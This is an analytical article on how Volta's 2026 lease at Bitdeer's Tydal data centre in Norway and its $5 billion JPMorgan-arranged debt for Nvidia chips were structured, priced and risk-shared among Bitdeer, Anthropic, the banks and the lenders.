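The lease should be very profitable for Bitdeer once the halls are full. The Block cites an analyst's estimate of $264 million a year in operating income on revenue of $294 million, which leaves only $30 million for running costs. With the same costs, first-year operating income would be closer to $203 million. Bitdeer could still recover its remaining $500 million of spending in about two and a half years, before interest and tax, but not the money it had already put into the site.

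### The letters of credit

Bitdeer wanted security for this rent because Volta was a new company. In August it expected Volta to provide letters of credit for about $1.3 billion, arranged by affiliates of JPMorgan and another global financial institution, which Bitdeer did not name.

The letters back Volta's obligations under the lease, according to w.media's account of the announcement. The Energy Mag pointed out that the lease is separate from Anthropic's contract, so some reports are mistaken in treating the letters as backing for that contract. If Anthropic stopped paying, the letters would not replace Volta's lost income. Bitdeer could draw on them only if Volta then failed to pay what it owed under the lease. The investors in the chip loan would have no claim on that money, although they would benefit if it kept the halls open while they looked for another customer.

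At the rents in the table, $1.3 billion would pay for the first five years and about three months, or just under half of what Volta owes before it can leave. The letters may be most useful after Anthropic's six years end. Volta would owe about $1.2 billion between then and the exit date, and the letters would cover all of it if they were still in place at full size. They would cover less rent if Bitdeer could also use them to recover unpaid electricity bills.

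Basit called the arrangement new to the industry, because a chip maker or a giant cloud company had backed earlier leases of this kind. A promise from a large bank also makes it easier for Bitdeer to borrow against the rent. But the letters are weak evidence that the banks trusted Volta, since investors in the term loan probably supplied the cash behind them.

None of this support was in place when Bitdeer announced the lease, and The Block reports that Bitdeer can terminate the lease if Volta misses certain milestones for providing the support. Volta therefore had to raise money on time to keep the lease as well as to buy the chips.

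Termination would have hurt both companies, but probably Volta more. Bitdeer could have offered the nearly finished halls to another tenant or used them for its own AI business, while Volta would have had nowhere to install the chips for its $10 billion customer.

### How other miners' leases compare

Other bitcoin miners signed data centre leases in 2026 with tenants whose credit was easier to judge. In May, Hut 8 leased out a site in Nueces County, Texas, for at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Hut 8 described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", and a landlord with such a tenant needs much less outside support.

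Hut 8's rent averages about $653 million a year, more than twice Bitdeer's, but its Texas campus is much bigger, with approval for up to 1 gigawatt. At Bitdeer's average of $202 per kilowatt a month, $653 million a year would pay for about 270 megawatts of IT capacity. Hut 8 therefore got a higher rent per kilowatt than Bitdeer only if it leased out less than 270 megawatts, and even then the two leases may divide running costs differently.

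The yearly increases in the Bitdeer and Hut 8 leases look the same. Three five-year extensions would raise the value of Hut 8's lease to $25.1 billion, almost exactly what a 3% annual increase would produce over 30 years. Bitdeer does not seem to have obtained steeper increases for accepting a riskier tenant.

Ionic Digital, the bitcoin miner that rents a Texas site to Nscale, is closer to Bitdeer's position because its tenant is also a neocloud. Bitdeer's letters of credit exceed Nvidia's $860.3 million guarantee of Nscale's rent, and they come from banks, whose ability to pay depends less directly on demand for AI chips than Nvidia's does.

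### Construction and the Norwegian response

Bitdeer planned to borrow the remaining $500 million for construction, and hoped to raise significantly more than that against the Tydal lease. In the meantime it had its own cash, but this fell from about $496 million at the end of June to $213.7 million at the end of September, as Jones (2026) reported in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89%*. Some of the difference may have gone into Tydal. Bitdeer could also sell shares. It had raised $457 million that way in the second quarter, partly to keep Tydal on schedule, and in August it registered to sell up to $1 billion more.

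On 20 November Viseth reported that several hundred people were at work on the site, fitting out the halls and installing large batteries and new fibre-optic cables. The schedule was very tight, but the plan was still to start operating at New Year. This would not necessarily bring Volta income in January, because CoreWeave usually takes about three months to install its equipment after delivery. If Volta takes as long after the handover, the first half of the capacity will start earning money around the end of March.

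Bryhni puts the campus's 180 megawatts at about half the electricity consumption of Trondheim, the largest city in the region. Volta's halls account for nearly three-quarters of the campus's power. He describes Tydal as a "breathing" data centre that can draw less from the grid when demand is high elsewhere. The site is due to have a battery able to supply the full 180 megawatts, which Viseth calls the largest in the Nordic countries. How long the battery could run the site depends on how much energy it stores. Separate high-voltage equipment will smooth out rapid swings in the GPUs' power use.

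Local politicians welcome the project. According to Evertiq, Jens Arne Kvello, a leading member of the municipal council, told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that places like Tydal usually have to subsidise employers to attract them, but that the opposite was true here. The municipality expects more than 100 permanent jobs. Digi.no reported in August that the data centre already had about 50 employees and expected 100 jobs in all, including experts working for its customers, so the number of new jobs may be nearer 50. That is still a lot for a place with 770 people. Bryhni said the company was building 15 houses, nine of which were ready.

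Norway does not require data centres to reuse their heat, but the company has laid pipes to carry heat from the site to a nearby municipal plot, where Bryhni hopes to see greenhouses or a fish farm. In the summer he also gave one million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 28 hours' use of Volta's 36,000 chips, to the research centre Simula Met and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

In November Statnett, the national grid operator, announced a complete halt to data centres. Viseth said this could have put Tydal in breach of contract and cost it a great deal of money, but a few hours later the company learned that it could start as planned. Norway also intends to introduce a licensing scheme for data centres. Bryhni expects Tydal to meet many of the scheme's requirements because the site follows Statnett's latest technical rules, but it may still need further work or expense.

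A lasting halt would make computing capacity in Norway scarcer, which could help Volta find another customer if it lost Anthropic. But if Volta lost the lease, its lenders would have more trouble finding another Norwegian building with enough power for the chips.

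## Volta's launch and JPMorgan's approach to lenders, August 2026

Volta launched publicly on 4 August 2026, the day Bitdeer named it as the tenant at Tydal. Volta (2026) announced a $10 billion partnership with an AI lab and a $5 billion programme to finance further data centres. By 27 August JPMorgan was asking lenders for $5 billion of debt, but outsiders could not tell whether this was the same $5 billion as the financing programme.

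### The founders

Ricard Boada, who is 33, set up Volta in January with £1 of share capital, according to company filings reported in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026). Boada had been a senior vice-president in the infrastructure group of Brookfield, a large asset manager, where he worked on a $5 billion partnership with Bloom Energy. Volta's other founder, Sofia Gumuzio, also came from Brookfield. Raghuram and Xu credit the two with building Brookfield's AI infrastructure business. They describe Boada as the specialist in financing and developing data centres and Gumuzio as the one with contacts in land and power.

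Volta got the skills to run a cloud service by buying technology from Genesis Cloud and taking on its team. Genesis had rented out GPUs in Europe since 2018 and served more than 20,000 users, so its engineers have experience managing groups of GPUs and selling access to them. Keeping 36,000 of the newest chips running for one very large customer is a different job, which Volta will attempt for the first time at Tydal.

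Volta had about 100 staff in London, Palo Alto and New York at its launch. According to Young, it may not file its first accounts until the end of September 2027, nine months after the target date for the first halls at Tydal. Lenders in 2026 would have to rely on the figures Volta and its banks chose to give them.

### The $300 million of equity

Volta raised $300 million in venture funding at a $2.4 billion valuation. If that valuation includes the new money and all the investors paid the same price per share, they got an eighth of the company. They probably own somewhat more, because Verdict reports that the money came from two rounds, and first-round investors usually pay less per share.

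Reports disagree about who led the funding. Verdict names Andreessen Horowitz and Altimeter Capital, a technology investor, while StorageReview adds Nvidia and the Spanish asset manager Azora. StorageReview may have combined the leaders of the two rounds. The family office of Michael Dell, founder of the company that supplies Volta's servers, also invested. Raghuram and Xu sit on Volta's board, so they know the company well but have more reason to praise it than ordinary investors do.

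The $300 million gives lenders little protection. It equals 6% of the debt that JPMorgan set out to raise, and Volta also needs some of it to pay salaries and develop other sites.

### What Volta does that a landlord doesn't

Volta says it "develops, finances, builds and operates" AI data centres. At Tydal, it leaves the building to Bitdeer and the servers to Dell. Volta finds the customer, borrows the money, buys the chips and runs the computing service.

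Bitdeer can collect its rent whether or not Volta's machines work, as long as Volta can pay. A company that only owned chips could lease them out and leave someone else to find power and a customer. Volta has promised its customer working computers, so it bears the cost if the building is late, the chips fail or the lenders refuse to fund the project. It keeps what is left after paying everyone else. Over six years it would receive $10 billion from its customer and pay Bitdeer about $1.5 billion in rent. Most of the rest would go towards chips, interest and running costs.

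Anthropic could in principle do without a company like Volta. It has signed a $9.1 billion, 20-year deal directly with another bitcoin miner, Riot Platforms, according to The Next Web. Volta probably appeals to Anthropic partly because Volta does the borrowing, which lets Anthropic use several billion dollars' worth of chips without buying them.

Volta's investors Raghuram and Xu call the company "the neocloud for Little Tech", using their firm's term for startups. They argue that most startups have only about 18 months of funding, so they can't sign the long contracts that lenders want. Because Volta arranges the financing itself, these customers don't need to bring a guarantor.

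Tydal is a weak test of that idea because its customer may be Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in one funding round in 2026, according to The Paypers. Lenders who accept Anthropic's promise to pay may still refuse to finance a site whose customers are small startups.

Boada wants computing to work "as reliably and invisibly as electricity", and Volta argues that investors should finance it like other infrastructure. The comparison favours Volta, because power lines can earn money for decades, while AI chips last about seven years even by the more optimistic estimates.

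### The other sites

According to StorageReview, Tydal is the first site in a development pipeline of more than 1 gigawatt across North America and Europe, and Volta aims to have several gigawatts running by 2030. The Decoder reports instead that Volta has already secured 1 gigawatt of power, which is a much stronger claim because developers often count sites in a pipeline before they have a firm grid connection or lease. Volta declined to answer when Young asked about the status of its projects.

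Tydal's 133 megawatts would make up about 13% of the 1 gigawatt. 中财网's *英伟达戴尔投资AI云公司Volta估值24亿美元* (2026), a brief news summary, mentions plans for Texas and Wyoming but names no sites there. Lenders had little reason to value the pipeline in August, except as a sign of where Volta might want to spend next.

### Who the customer is

Volta's announcement called its customer only an "AI Lab". Bloomberg reported the same day that the customer was Anthropic, citing people who asked for anonymity because the deal was not public. Bloomberg also reported that the contract was for six years. WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* notes that both details came from media reports and that the companies had not confirmed them.

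Other outlets soon blurred this distinction. Young, for example, attributes the partnership with Anthropic to Volta, and Verdict includes the six-year term in its account of Volta's announcement. These articles add no independent evidence. The Paypers reports that Boada would not name the client and that Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment.

Neither Volta nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed the deal since. In October, when the banks were selling the loan, DiMauro and Hoffman still described Volta's debt as being for an "Anthropic-backed project in Norway". "Backed" is imprecise, because there is no sign that Anthropic has invested in the site or guaranteed the debt.

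Bloomberg is very likely right that the customer is Anthropic, since its report closely matches Volta's announcement, and *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (Ticong, 2026) treats the two as describing the same deal. But lenders also need to know whether Anthropic must pay for capacity it doesn't use, whether it can leave early, and how much it pays in advance, and Volta has not published these terms.

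### The price per GPU-hour

Volta did not disclose the number of chips at its launch, so the price only became possible to estimate once the figure of about 36,000 emerged. Spread evenly over six years, $10 billion is about $1.67 billion a year, or roughly $46,300 for each GPU. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives:

$10 billion ÷ (6 × 36,000 × 8,760) ≈ $5.29 per GPU-hour

This average assumes that the capacity is always available. If the six years start when Bitdeer hands over the first half of the site, and the second half follows three months later, Anthropic gets slightly fewer GPU-hours and the price rises to about $5.40. Anthropic would also pay more if it buys electricity separately. Each GPU accounts for up to 3.7 kilowatts at the grid connection, so power at a hypothetical 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 18 cents per GPU-hour.

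A larger uncertainty is how much of the $10 billion is for service from Norway. The Energy Mag writes that only part of the service is expected to come from Tydal. If Tydal supplied three-quarters of it, the price there would be about $3.96 per GPU-hour, or $2.64 if it supplied half. But Raghuram and Xu, who as directors should know, describe the deal as a $10 billion partnership for the 133-megawatt site in Norway.

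The cost of the chips also makes the higher price more likely. The chip loan is roughly $103,000 per GPU. At $5.29 an hour, Volta would earn that much in about 2.6 years, after rent of about $6,900 a year per GPU but before electricity, staff and interest. At $2.64 an hour, it would need more than six years, which is longer than the contract lasts, so lenders would have little reason to finance the chips.

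Rental prices for other chips are a poor guide to Volta's. Volta will use Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's newest generation, which probably had almost no rental market in August. Older chips do less computing per hour. Hourly rentals also tend to cost more than long commitments, especially in a year when, according to Raghuram and Xu, the biggest technology companies had outbid others for much of the short-term supply.

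CoreWeave's own payback estimate of about two and a half years, which counts customers' prepayments, is a better comparison. Volta's figure of 2.6 years leaves out electricity and staff, which would make the payback longer, so Anthropic doesn't seem to be paying an unusually high price. Volta may even be earning less on its equipment than CoreWeave expected to. A company with no track record may well have had to offer a discount to win its first customer.

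### Anthropic's other deals

Volta is one of many suppliers to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, lists Amazon, which has put up to $25 billion into Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, along with Google and Broadcom, AMD, and CoreWeave. AMD is deploying two gigawatts of GPUs for Anthropic, about 15 times the power of Volta's halls. Anthropic also has a $45 billion deal with Nscale, according to The Next Web, and agreements with SpaceX and the cloud company Akamai, according to The Paypers.

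Anthropic looks able to afford its payments to Volta. The $1.67 billion is less than 6% of its annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion by the time of its deal with Google and Broadcom. But Anthropic has also made commitments to many other suppliers, which it must pay from the same revenue and investors' money.

Volta also depends on Anthropic much more than Anthropic depends on Volta. Anthropic is Volta's only announced customer, but it would still have most of its computing capacity if it lost Tydal.

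### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Critics object to a chip maker owning part of its customer, as Nvidia does with Volta, because the chip maker can invest money in the customer, receive it back as an order and report it as revenue. The sale then looks like independent demand, although the seller helped pay for it. The Decoder cites Volta as a clear example of these ties and relays a warning that they could worsen losses if demand for AI disappoints.

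The usual reply is that an outside customer pays for the capacity, and Volta's figures partly support it. Nvidia was one of at least six investors in the $300 million funding. Even if Nvidia had supplied the entire sum and Volta had spent it all on chips, it would equal only about 8% of the $3.7 billion Volta is borrowing to buy them. Most of the money for the chips comes from lenders, who will want Anthropic's payments to cover what they are owed.

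Nvidia made a similar argument in August about its $500 billion financing plan, saying the institutions involved would independently assess each customer, its demand and cash flow, and what the equipment would be worth later. Outside lenders provide a check on Nvidia because they lose money if they finance chips that nobody needs. But they can all make the same mistake, particularly when many of them are eager to lend to AI companies.

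Amazon and AMD, which both supply Anthropic with computing, have also invested in it or agreed to, so some of the money Anthropic spends on chips and cloud services comes from companies that sell them. But Anthropic also has $30 billion of annualised revenue from its users, which matters more for Volta. If those users kept paying, Nvidia's small stake in Volta would do lenders little harm.

As both chip supplier and shareholder, Nvidia has different incentives from the lenders. It profits from the chips when it sells them, while the lenders wait years for repayment. Its shares give it a reason to want Volta to survive, and perhaps to deliver the chips on time, but they don't oblige it to put in more money if Volta gets into trouble.

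### JPMorgan starts looking for lenders

On 27 August, The Next Web reported JPMorgan's approach to lenders, citing people familiar with the financing. Neither company would comment. When a bank sounds out lenders, it describes a proposed loan to them privately and asks what terms they might accept. The lenders promise nothing at this stage, and the bank can still change the size or structure of the debt.

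Few details of the loan were public. The money was for Volta's "buildout of AI data centres", so it was unclear whether all of it would go to Norway. The August report gave no interest rate and did not mention the division into two loans or whether JPMorgan would provide the money itself if investors refused.

On 4 August Raghuram and Xu wrote that Volta had assembled the site, equity and debt for Norway. That claim came into doubt three weeks later, when JPMorgan was still looking for lenders. Volta may have had banks ready to organise the debt and perhaps to provide some of it.

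The Next Web expected lenders to ask first about the four years between the end of Anthropic's contract and Volta's earliest exit from the lease. Lenders would also have wanted to know who would pay if Anthropic didn't, and on that question Volta compared badly with another Anthropic project raising money that month. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes that project's $16 billion package for a site in Texas. Google is backing the senior debt there, which is repaid first, while Volta's lenders would have no such backer.

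Lenders also had plenty of other AI debt to buy. Companies had borrowed roughly $600 billion for data centres and AI since 2025, according to The Next Web. Volta's $5 billion was less than 1% of that, but Volta was a borrower with no record, and in the same month CoreWeave had to offer lenders better terms on its own loan.

### Is Azora's $5 billion the same money?

The Next Web noted that nobody had said whether JPMorgan was raising the $5 billion that Volta had already announced with Azora, or a second $5 billion. The two sums were equal and became public within a month of each other, so it was reasonable to suspect they were the same money. Azora, which owns shares in Volta, manages more than $20 billion of property and infrastructure.

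The Azora programme and JPMorgan's debt package are probably separate. StorageReview reports that the Azora programme is for future developments, and UKTN's *Volta emerges from stealth with £7.4bn AI lab partnership* describes it as financing for the "next generation" of Volta's data centres. JPMorgan's debt turned out to be for Tydal, Volta's first data centre.

The type of money also seems to differ. Raghuram and Xu write that the programme provides project equity alongside senior debt led by international banks. Project equity is an ownership stake in a single site, usually through a company set up to own that site, and its holders get paid only after the lenders do. Volta calls Azora's money "non-dilutive", which fits, because investors would own part of a site and Volta would not have to issue new shares in itself.

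Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*, gives a conflicting account, in which Azora arranges the $5 billion "from a mix of banks". That sounds much more like what JPMorgan was doing. Raghuram and Xu's account is more reliable because both are Volta directors. They also mention banks, but as the source of separate debt, and a shorter account could easily have merged the two debts.

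The size of Volta's plans also makes more sense if Azora's money is equity. At Tydal, Volta is borrowing $3.7 billion to buy chips for 133 megawatts. At the same rate, filling 1 gigawatt would take nearly $28 billion. Azora's $5 billion alone would buy chips for only about 180 megawatts. As equity, it could support much more borrowing and make up about 15% of the total.

Azora may not have the whole $5 billion ready to spend. The sum is up to a quarter of everything it manages, and StorageReview describes a structure meant to attract institutional investors, so Azora probably expects to raise much of the money from others as Volta finds sites. Azora does seem serious about this kind of investment, since Economía Digital's *El nuevo negocio de Azora con Nvidia* (2026) reports that it is going beyond the traditional data centre business by investing directly in Nvidia GPUs.

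Some of Azora's money may still have gone into Tydal. Raghuram and Xu say the Norwegian site has project equity but don't name the investor or give the amount. The amount mattered to anyone JPMorgan approached because whoever supplied the equity would lose money before the lenders did. With $500 million of project equity, for example, the site could lose that much value before the lenders lost anything.

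## The loan offered to investors, early October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had underwritten only about a quarter of Volta's debt, which they had started selling the week before. That quarter was the $1.3 billion term loan, which Volta would get whatever investors decided. For the $3.7 billion chip loan the banks promised only to look for buyers, who had until 5 p.m. in New York on 14 October to commit.

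### The terms

The day after Bloomberg's report, 李 added details from PitchBook LCD. Volta wanted to borrow $5.012 billion for six years, including $3.712 billion through the chip loan. Neither loan had a credit rating. The banks offered both at 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points over SOFR and 97 to 98 cents on the dollar, for a yield of 11.21% to 11.75%. Both ends of that range fit the four-year approximation if the benchmark is about 4.5%.

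CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan that summer yielded about 10.44%, so Volta was offering roughly 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points more. CoreWeave had credit ratings, several years of accounts and a parent company with billions in revenue behind the debt. Volta had none of these, so the extra yield was small for the added risk, and the banks had to improve the terms before investors would buy.

The loan was still expensive for Volta. At 97 to 98 cents on the dollar, it would receive $100 million to $150 million less than it owed, a third to a half of all the venture funding it had raised. If it drew the whole sum at once, first-year interest would be about $545 million, or about a third of what Anthropic is due to pay in an average year.

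Some people in the market think AI companies can afford such rates. 李 cites Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs, who relays Broadcom chief executive Hock Tan's view that demand for computing still exceeds supply and that leading AI labs earn enough to afford expensive financing. Goldman was selling Volta's loan and Broadcom supplies chips to AI labs, so both firms benefit if lenders believe this. The argument also fits Anthropic better than Volta, which pays the interest and had presumably agreed a price with Anthropic by August, before it knew what its debt would cost. Unless the contract lets Volta raise that price, a higher interest rate reduces Volta's margin, however much Anthropic earns.

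### The term loan

On PitchBook's description, Volta can't spend the $1.3 billion. It borrows the money so that banks will stand behind its rent:

1. Investors hand Volta the $1.3 billion, less the discount.
2. Volta puts the cash in an account and pledges it to the banks that issue the letters of credit.
3. Those banks give Bitdeer letters of credit for about $1.3 billion.
4. Volta pays its rent from what it earns. As long as it does, the banks pay nothing and the cash stays in the account.
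5. If Volta misses a payment, Bitdeer sends the banks a demand. Banks generally have to pay on a letter of credit if the documents are in order, even if the tenant disputes the bill.
6. The banks pay Bitdeer and take the same amount from the account.

If Volta paid none of its first full year's rent, about $233 million, Bitdeer could collect that sum from the banks, and the account would fall to about $1.07 billion. Volta would still owe its investors $1.3 billion, so they would have 82 cents of cash behind each dollar they had lent. The investors couldn't take that cash while the letters remained in force, because the banks would need it to cover further claims from Bitdeer.

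The term loan is described as first-lien, meaning its lenders have first claim on whatever assets secure it. The banks issuing the letters of credit presumably come ahead of them on the cash. Volta has not said what else secures the loan, which also matters to investors in the chip loan. If Volta failed, the letters of credit used up all the cash and the chips sold for $2 billion, chip loan investors with the only claim on the chips would recover about 54 cents on the dollar. If they had to share the proceeds with the term loan's investors in proportion to what each group was owed, both would recover about 40 cents.

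Reassuring the landlord this way is expensive. Volta would pay about $140 million a year in interest on the term loan. If the account earned the benchmark rate, Volta would earn back nearly $60 million a year. The net cost would be more than $80 million a year before any fees for the letters, or over a third of the first year's rent. The discount is a smaller problem. A $1.3 billion loan sold at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar would raise $26 million to $39 million less than the amount the letters cover, and Volta would have to find the difference elsewhere if the banks wanted cash for the full amount.

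In Bloomberg's account, carried by The Business Times, Volta instead uses the term loan to make its lease payments. The matching sums and the loan's formal name count against this version, as does the cost of borrowing. The $1.3 billion would cover more than five years of rent, so Volta would have little reason to borrow it all in 2026 and pay about 11% on cash it wouldn't use until 2031.

The lease is even stronger evidence for PitchBook's account, because Volta has to provide the letters to keep the lease. If Volta spent the term loan on rent, then to obtain the letters it would need another $1.3 billion or a bank willing to trust a company founded that January. Nobody has reported either. Bloomberg may be describing the same arrangement in fewer words, since the cash would in effect pay the rent if Volta didn't.

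A six-year term loan made in October 2026 would fall due in October 2032, shortly before Anthropic's contract would end if it began when Bitdeer handed over the first halls. Volta can't leave the lease until about four years after that, when The Energy Mag reports it can do so without paying a fee. If Volta repaid its investors with the cash in the account, the letters would lose their backing just as Bitdeer was most likely to need them. Volta would then have to borrow again, find banks willing to issue letters without cash backing, or persuade Bitdeer to accept less protection. The lease may let the letters get smaller over time, but neither company has said so.

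### The chip loan

The $3.712 billion chip loan works out to about $103,000 for each of the roughly 36,000 GPUs. After the discount, Volta would have $100,000 to $101,000 to spend on each.

That money has to buy more than the GPU itself. Volta is installing Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, whose main product is a liquid-cooled rack containing 72 GPUs, 36 central processors and the networking that connects them. 36,000 GPUs would fill exactly 500 of these racks, each with about $7.4 million of debt and up to 242 kilowatts of power. Volta also needs storage and a network to link the racks, and it has to pay Dell for its part of the work. Reports of the sale describe the loan only as money for GPUs, so it is unclear whether the loan also covers those extras, the banks' fees and the interest due before Anthropic starts paying.

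The amount of equity beneath the loan is also unknown. The only figure Volta has published is the $300 million it raised from venture investors, and that was for the whole company.

CoreWeave's loans give an idea of what lenders usually ask for. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts CoreWeave's summer loan at 70% of the cost of the GPUs, even though CoreWeave guaranteed it. According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an earlier CoreWeave facility advances 90% for one class of customer contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% for the next, reportedly OpenAI's. The table applies these percentages to Volta's $3.712 billion.

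| Share of equipment cost that the loan covers | Total equipment cost | Money needed from elsewhere | Equipment cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5.30 billion | $1.59 billion | $147,000 |
| 75% | $4.95 billion | $1.24 billion | $137,000 |
| 90% | $4.12 billion | $0.41 billion | $115,000 |
| 100% | $3.71 billion | None | $103,000 |

Even if Volta spent all $300 million of its venture funding on equipment, that would cover only about 7.5% of the cost. CoreWeave expects its next loan to finance more than 90% of the spending it supports, but that loan is expected to have an investment-grade rating and, according to Bloomberg, to be backed by a contract with Meta. Volta's lenders had neither, and they either accepted unusually little equity or relied on money from another party.

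The project equity that Raghuram and Xu mention probably covered some of the gap between the loan and the project's cost. Anthropic may also have paid in advance. CoreWeave's customers have typically paid 15% to 25% of a contract's value up front, and the same share of $10 billion would be $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. That could fill most or all of the gap even if the loan covered only 70% of the cost.

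An advance payment protects lenders less than equity does, because it reduces the income the contract will bring in later. Cape Fear Advisors found that in CoreWeave loans with public terms, lenders account for this by subtracting what the customer has already paid from the value of the contract.

Volta's repayment schedule is not public either. It could resemble those of other chip loans. Lambda, for example, will fully repay its loan by the end of 2030, on a schedule based on its customer's payments and the useful life of the GPUs, according to BCR Publishing. Volta's loan could instead have nearly all the principal due at the end, as is customary in the leveraged loan market.

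At 11% interest, equal yearly payments of about $877 million would clear the chip loan in six years. After three years Volta would owe $2.1 billion, or about $60,000 per GPU. If all the principal came due at the end, Volta would pay $408 million a year in interest, but after three years it would still owe $103,000 on each ageing GPU. To be repaid in 2032, the lenders would depend on Volta saving several billion dollars or finding someone to refinance the debt.

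Gradual repayment would also raise the lenders' return, because they would earn the discount sooner. At 97 cents and the higher spread, equal yearly payments yield about 12.1%, compared with 11.7% if the principal comes due at the end. The banks' top figure of 11.75% is closer to 11.7%, but it also matches the four-year convention, so it is weak evidence about the repayment schedule.

Whatever the schedule, the loan probably ends before the contract does. If Anthropic's six-year contract starts on 31 December 2026, the earliest possible date, its last two and a half months of payments, about $350 million, will arrive after the loan falls due. Volta will also owe interest for several months before it receives any income, unless it can draw the money in stages as the equipment arrives.

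### Why the banks underwrote only the term loan

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have not explained their decision. The Hong Kong Economic Journal calls it a rare step to limit the banks' own exposure. The structure of the two loans suggests why they chose to limit it where they did.

Volta needed the term loan. It needed the letters of credit to keep its lease, and nobody would finance the chips without a lease. A best-efforts sale of the term loan would have made the whole project depend on investor demand in one week of October. JPMorgan had also advised Volta on the lease, and Bitdeer had told its shareholders to expect letters of credit arranged by JPMorgan's affiliates.

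An unsold term loan would also have been easier for the banks to hold. Bitdeer could have claimed little of the cash in the account before handing over the halls and charging rent, so the banks could have tried again to sell the loan in those first months with nearly all the money still there. The chip loan's money goes to suppliers when Volta pays for the equipment, so a bank left holding that loan would have a claim on machines in Norway and on a contract that had not yet produced any income.

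The chip loan is also nearly three times as large as the term loan. An underwriter would have lost about $37 million for every cent its price fell below the level Volta had agreed to accept, compared with $13 million on the term loan. If the banks had promised Volta 97 cents on the dollar and investors would pay only 90, the banks would have lost about $260 million on the chip loan before counting their fees.

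The Decoder reports that loans for data centres had already grown so large that some banks were reaching their internal limits on lending to any one borrower or industry. A bank lending to a big company can limit its risk by buying insurance against default. Fortune (2025) cites Morgan Stanley research suggesting that lenders to Oracle's data centres helped drive up the price of insuring Oracle's debt. There was almost certainly no market for insurance on Volta's debt, so the surest way for the banks to avoid the risk was not to hold the loan themselves.

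李 treats the decision as a warning about chip debt in general. On this view, banks still want the fees from AI loans but no longer want to be left holding the loans. Some evidence supports this view. Morgan Stanley had paid investors to take on part of its data centre risk, and the investment firm Blue Owl had failed to find outside money for a $4 billion CoreWeave data centre project. The Hong Kong Economic Journal describes JPMorgan and Goldman as scaling back their commitment and no longer seeking to underwrite the full amount. If the two banks had once meant to underwrite the full amount, they became more worried between August and October. But the newspaper may only be comparing the deal with normal practice.

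The decision could also reflect ordinary caution about an untested borrower. Goldman had placed Nscale's chip loan in February, and a placement agent finds lenders but does not usually promise to lend its own money. So best-efforts sales of chip debt were probably not new, at least when the buyers were private credit funds. Volta's loan stood out because the banks were offering it in the leveraged loan market, where borrowers expect banks to underwrite loans.

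JPMorgan and Goldman most likely did not want to risk $3.7 billion on a loan that combined a new borrower, a customer without a giant company's guarantee and collateral that loses value quickly. They might have accepted any one of these alone. Caution about Volta can't fully explain the decision, because Volta was the borrower on both loans and the banks underwrote one of them. Banks had not given up on chip debt either, as CoreWeave was preparing another chip loan in November and expected to pay only 7% to 7.5%. If banks refuse to underwrite a chip loan for an established company with an investment-grade customer, that will be much better evidence for 李's view.

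The banks offered both loans at the same spread and discount, which suggests they did not expect investors to demand more for the chip loan. This is weak evidence against the idea that the chips were the main problem. The banks may have kept the terms equal to make the package easier to sell. But investors also had good reason to see the risks as similar, since if either loan failed, the most likely cause would be Anthropic not paying.

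### Where the risk goes

Once investors buy the debt, they bear most of the losses if Volta fails. CLOs are the usual buyers of leveraged loans, but the lack of a credit rating made this debt awkward for them. Private credit funds depend less on ratings, and their managers can negotiate terms directly. Funds run by Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx led Nscale's chip loan, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*, so some private lenders were already willing to take this kind of risk in Europe.

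Insurers also finance AI projects, and 李 names Japanese life insurers alongside Apollo and Blackstone. Life insurers need steady income for decades, so long leases suit them better than chips. They also tend to prefer highly rated debt, so an insurer would be more likely to take on Volta's risk through a private credit fund or the safer debt of a CLO than to buy the loan itself.

Volta had to compete for all this money with a much larger Anthropic project. On 5 October, banks began selling a $42 billion secured loan to finance computing for Anthropic, according to an IFR report that 李 cites. Broadcom was backing that loan, so investors could lend against Anthropic's demand for computing with a large chip company's support. Investors who had already bought some of that debt might not want more exposure to the same customer.

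Selling a loan does not necessarily remove the risk from the banking system. The Bank of England has warned that banks can still bear it indirectly by lending to private credit funds. If a fund buys $100 million of chip loans with $60 million from its investors and $40 million from a bank, the investors bear the first $60 million of losses. A $75 million loss would wipe out the investors and cost the bank $15 million.

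One failed loan would rarely do that much damage, because banks usually lend to funds against many loans at once. This protects banks less if a fund has bought a lot of AI debt, since a fall in demand for computing could hurt many borrowers together and reduce the resale value of all their chips. CLOs can also pass risk back to banks, which buy much of their safest debt.

JPMorgan put its exposure to private credit firms at $50 billion, more than 13 times the size of Volta's chip loan, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Tally $100 Billion of Private-Credit Loans as Calm Urged* (2026). Wells Fargo reported about $36 billion and Citigroup $22 billion. Citigroup said it had never lost money on its portfolio, which suggests that the funds' investors had absorbed any losses so far. But much of the debt for AI chips is only a year or two old, so Citigroup's record is weak evidence of how that debt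 would perform in a slump.

JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said that the bank's exposure to AI had spread to construction loans, the stock market and the credit lines that companies use for day-to-day expenses, according to 李. By not underwriting Volta's chip loan, the bank avoided adding a large loan to this exposure, but a downturn in AI could still cause it losses in all these areas.

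Banks can also keep a group of loans and pass on some of the risk through a significant risk transfer, in which they pay investors to cover some of the losses. For example, investors might agree to cover the first $100 million of losses on $1 billion of loans. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reported that in late November JPMorgan and Citigroup were looking for investors to do this with some of their AI loans. If those investors have borrowed from banks, some of the risk goes back to those banks.

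## The sale and its aftermath, October to December 2026

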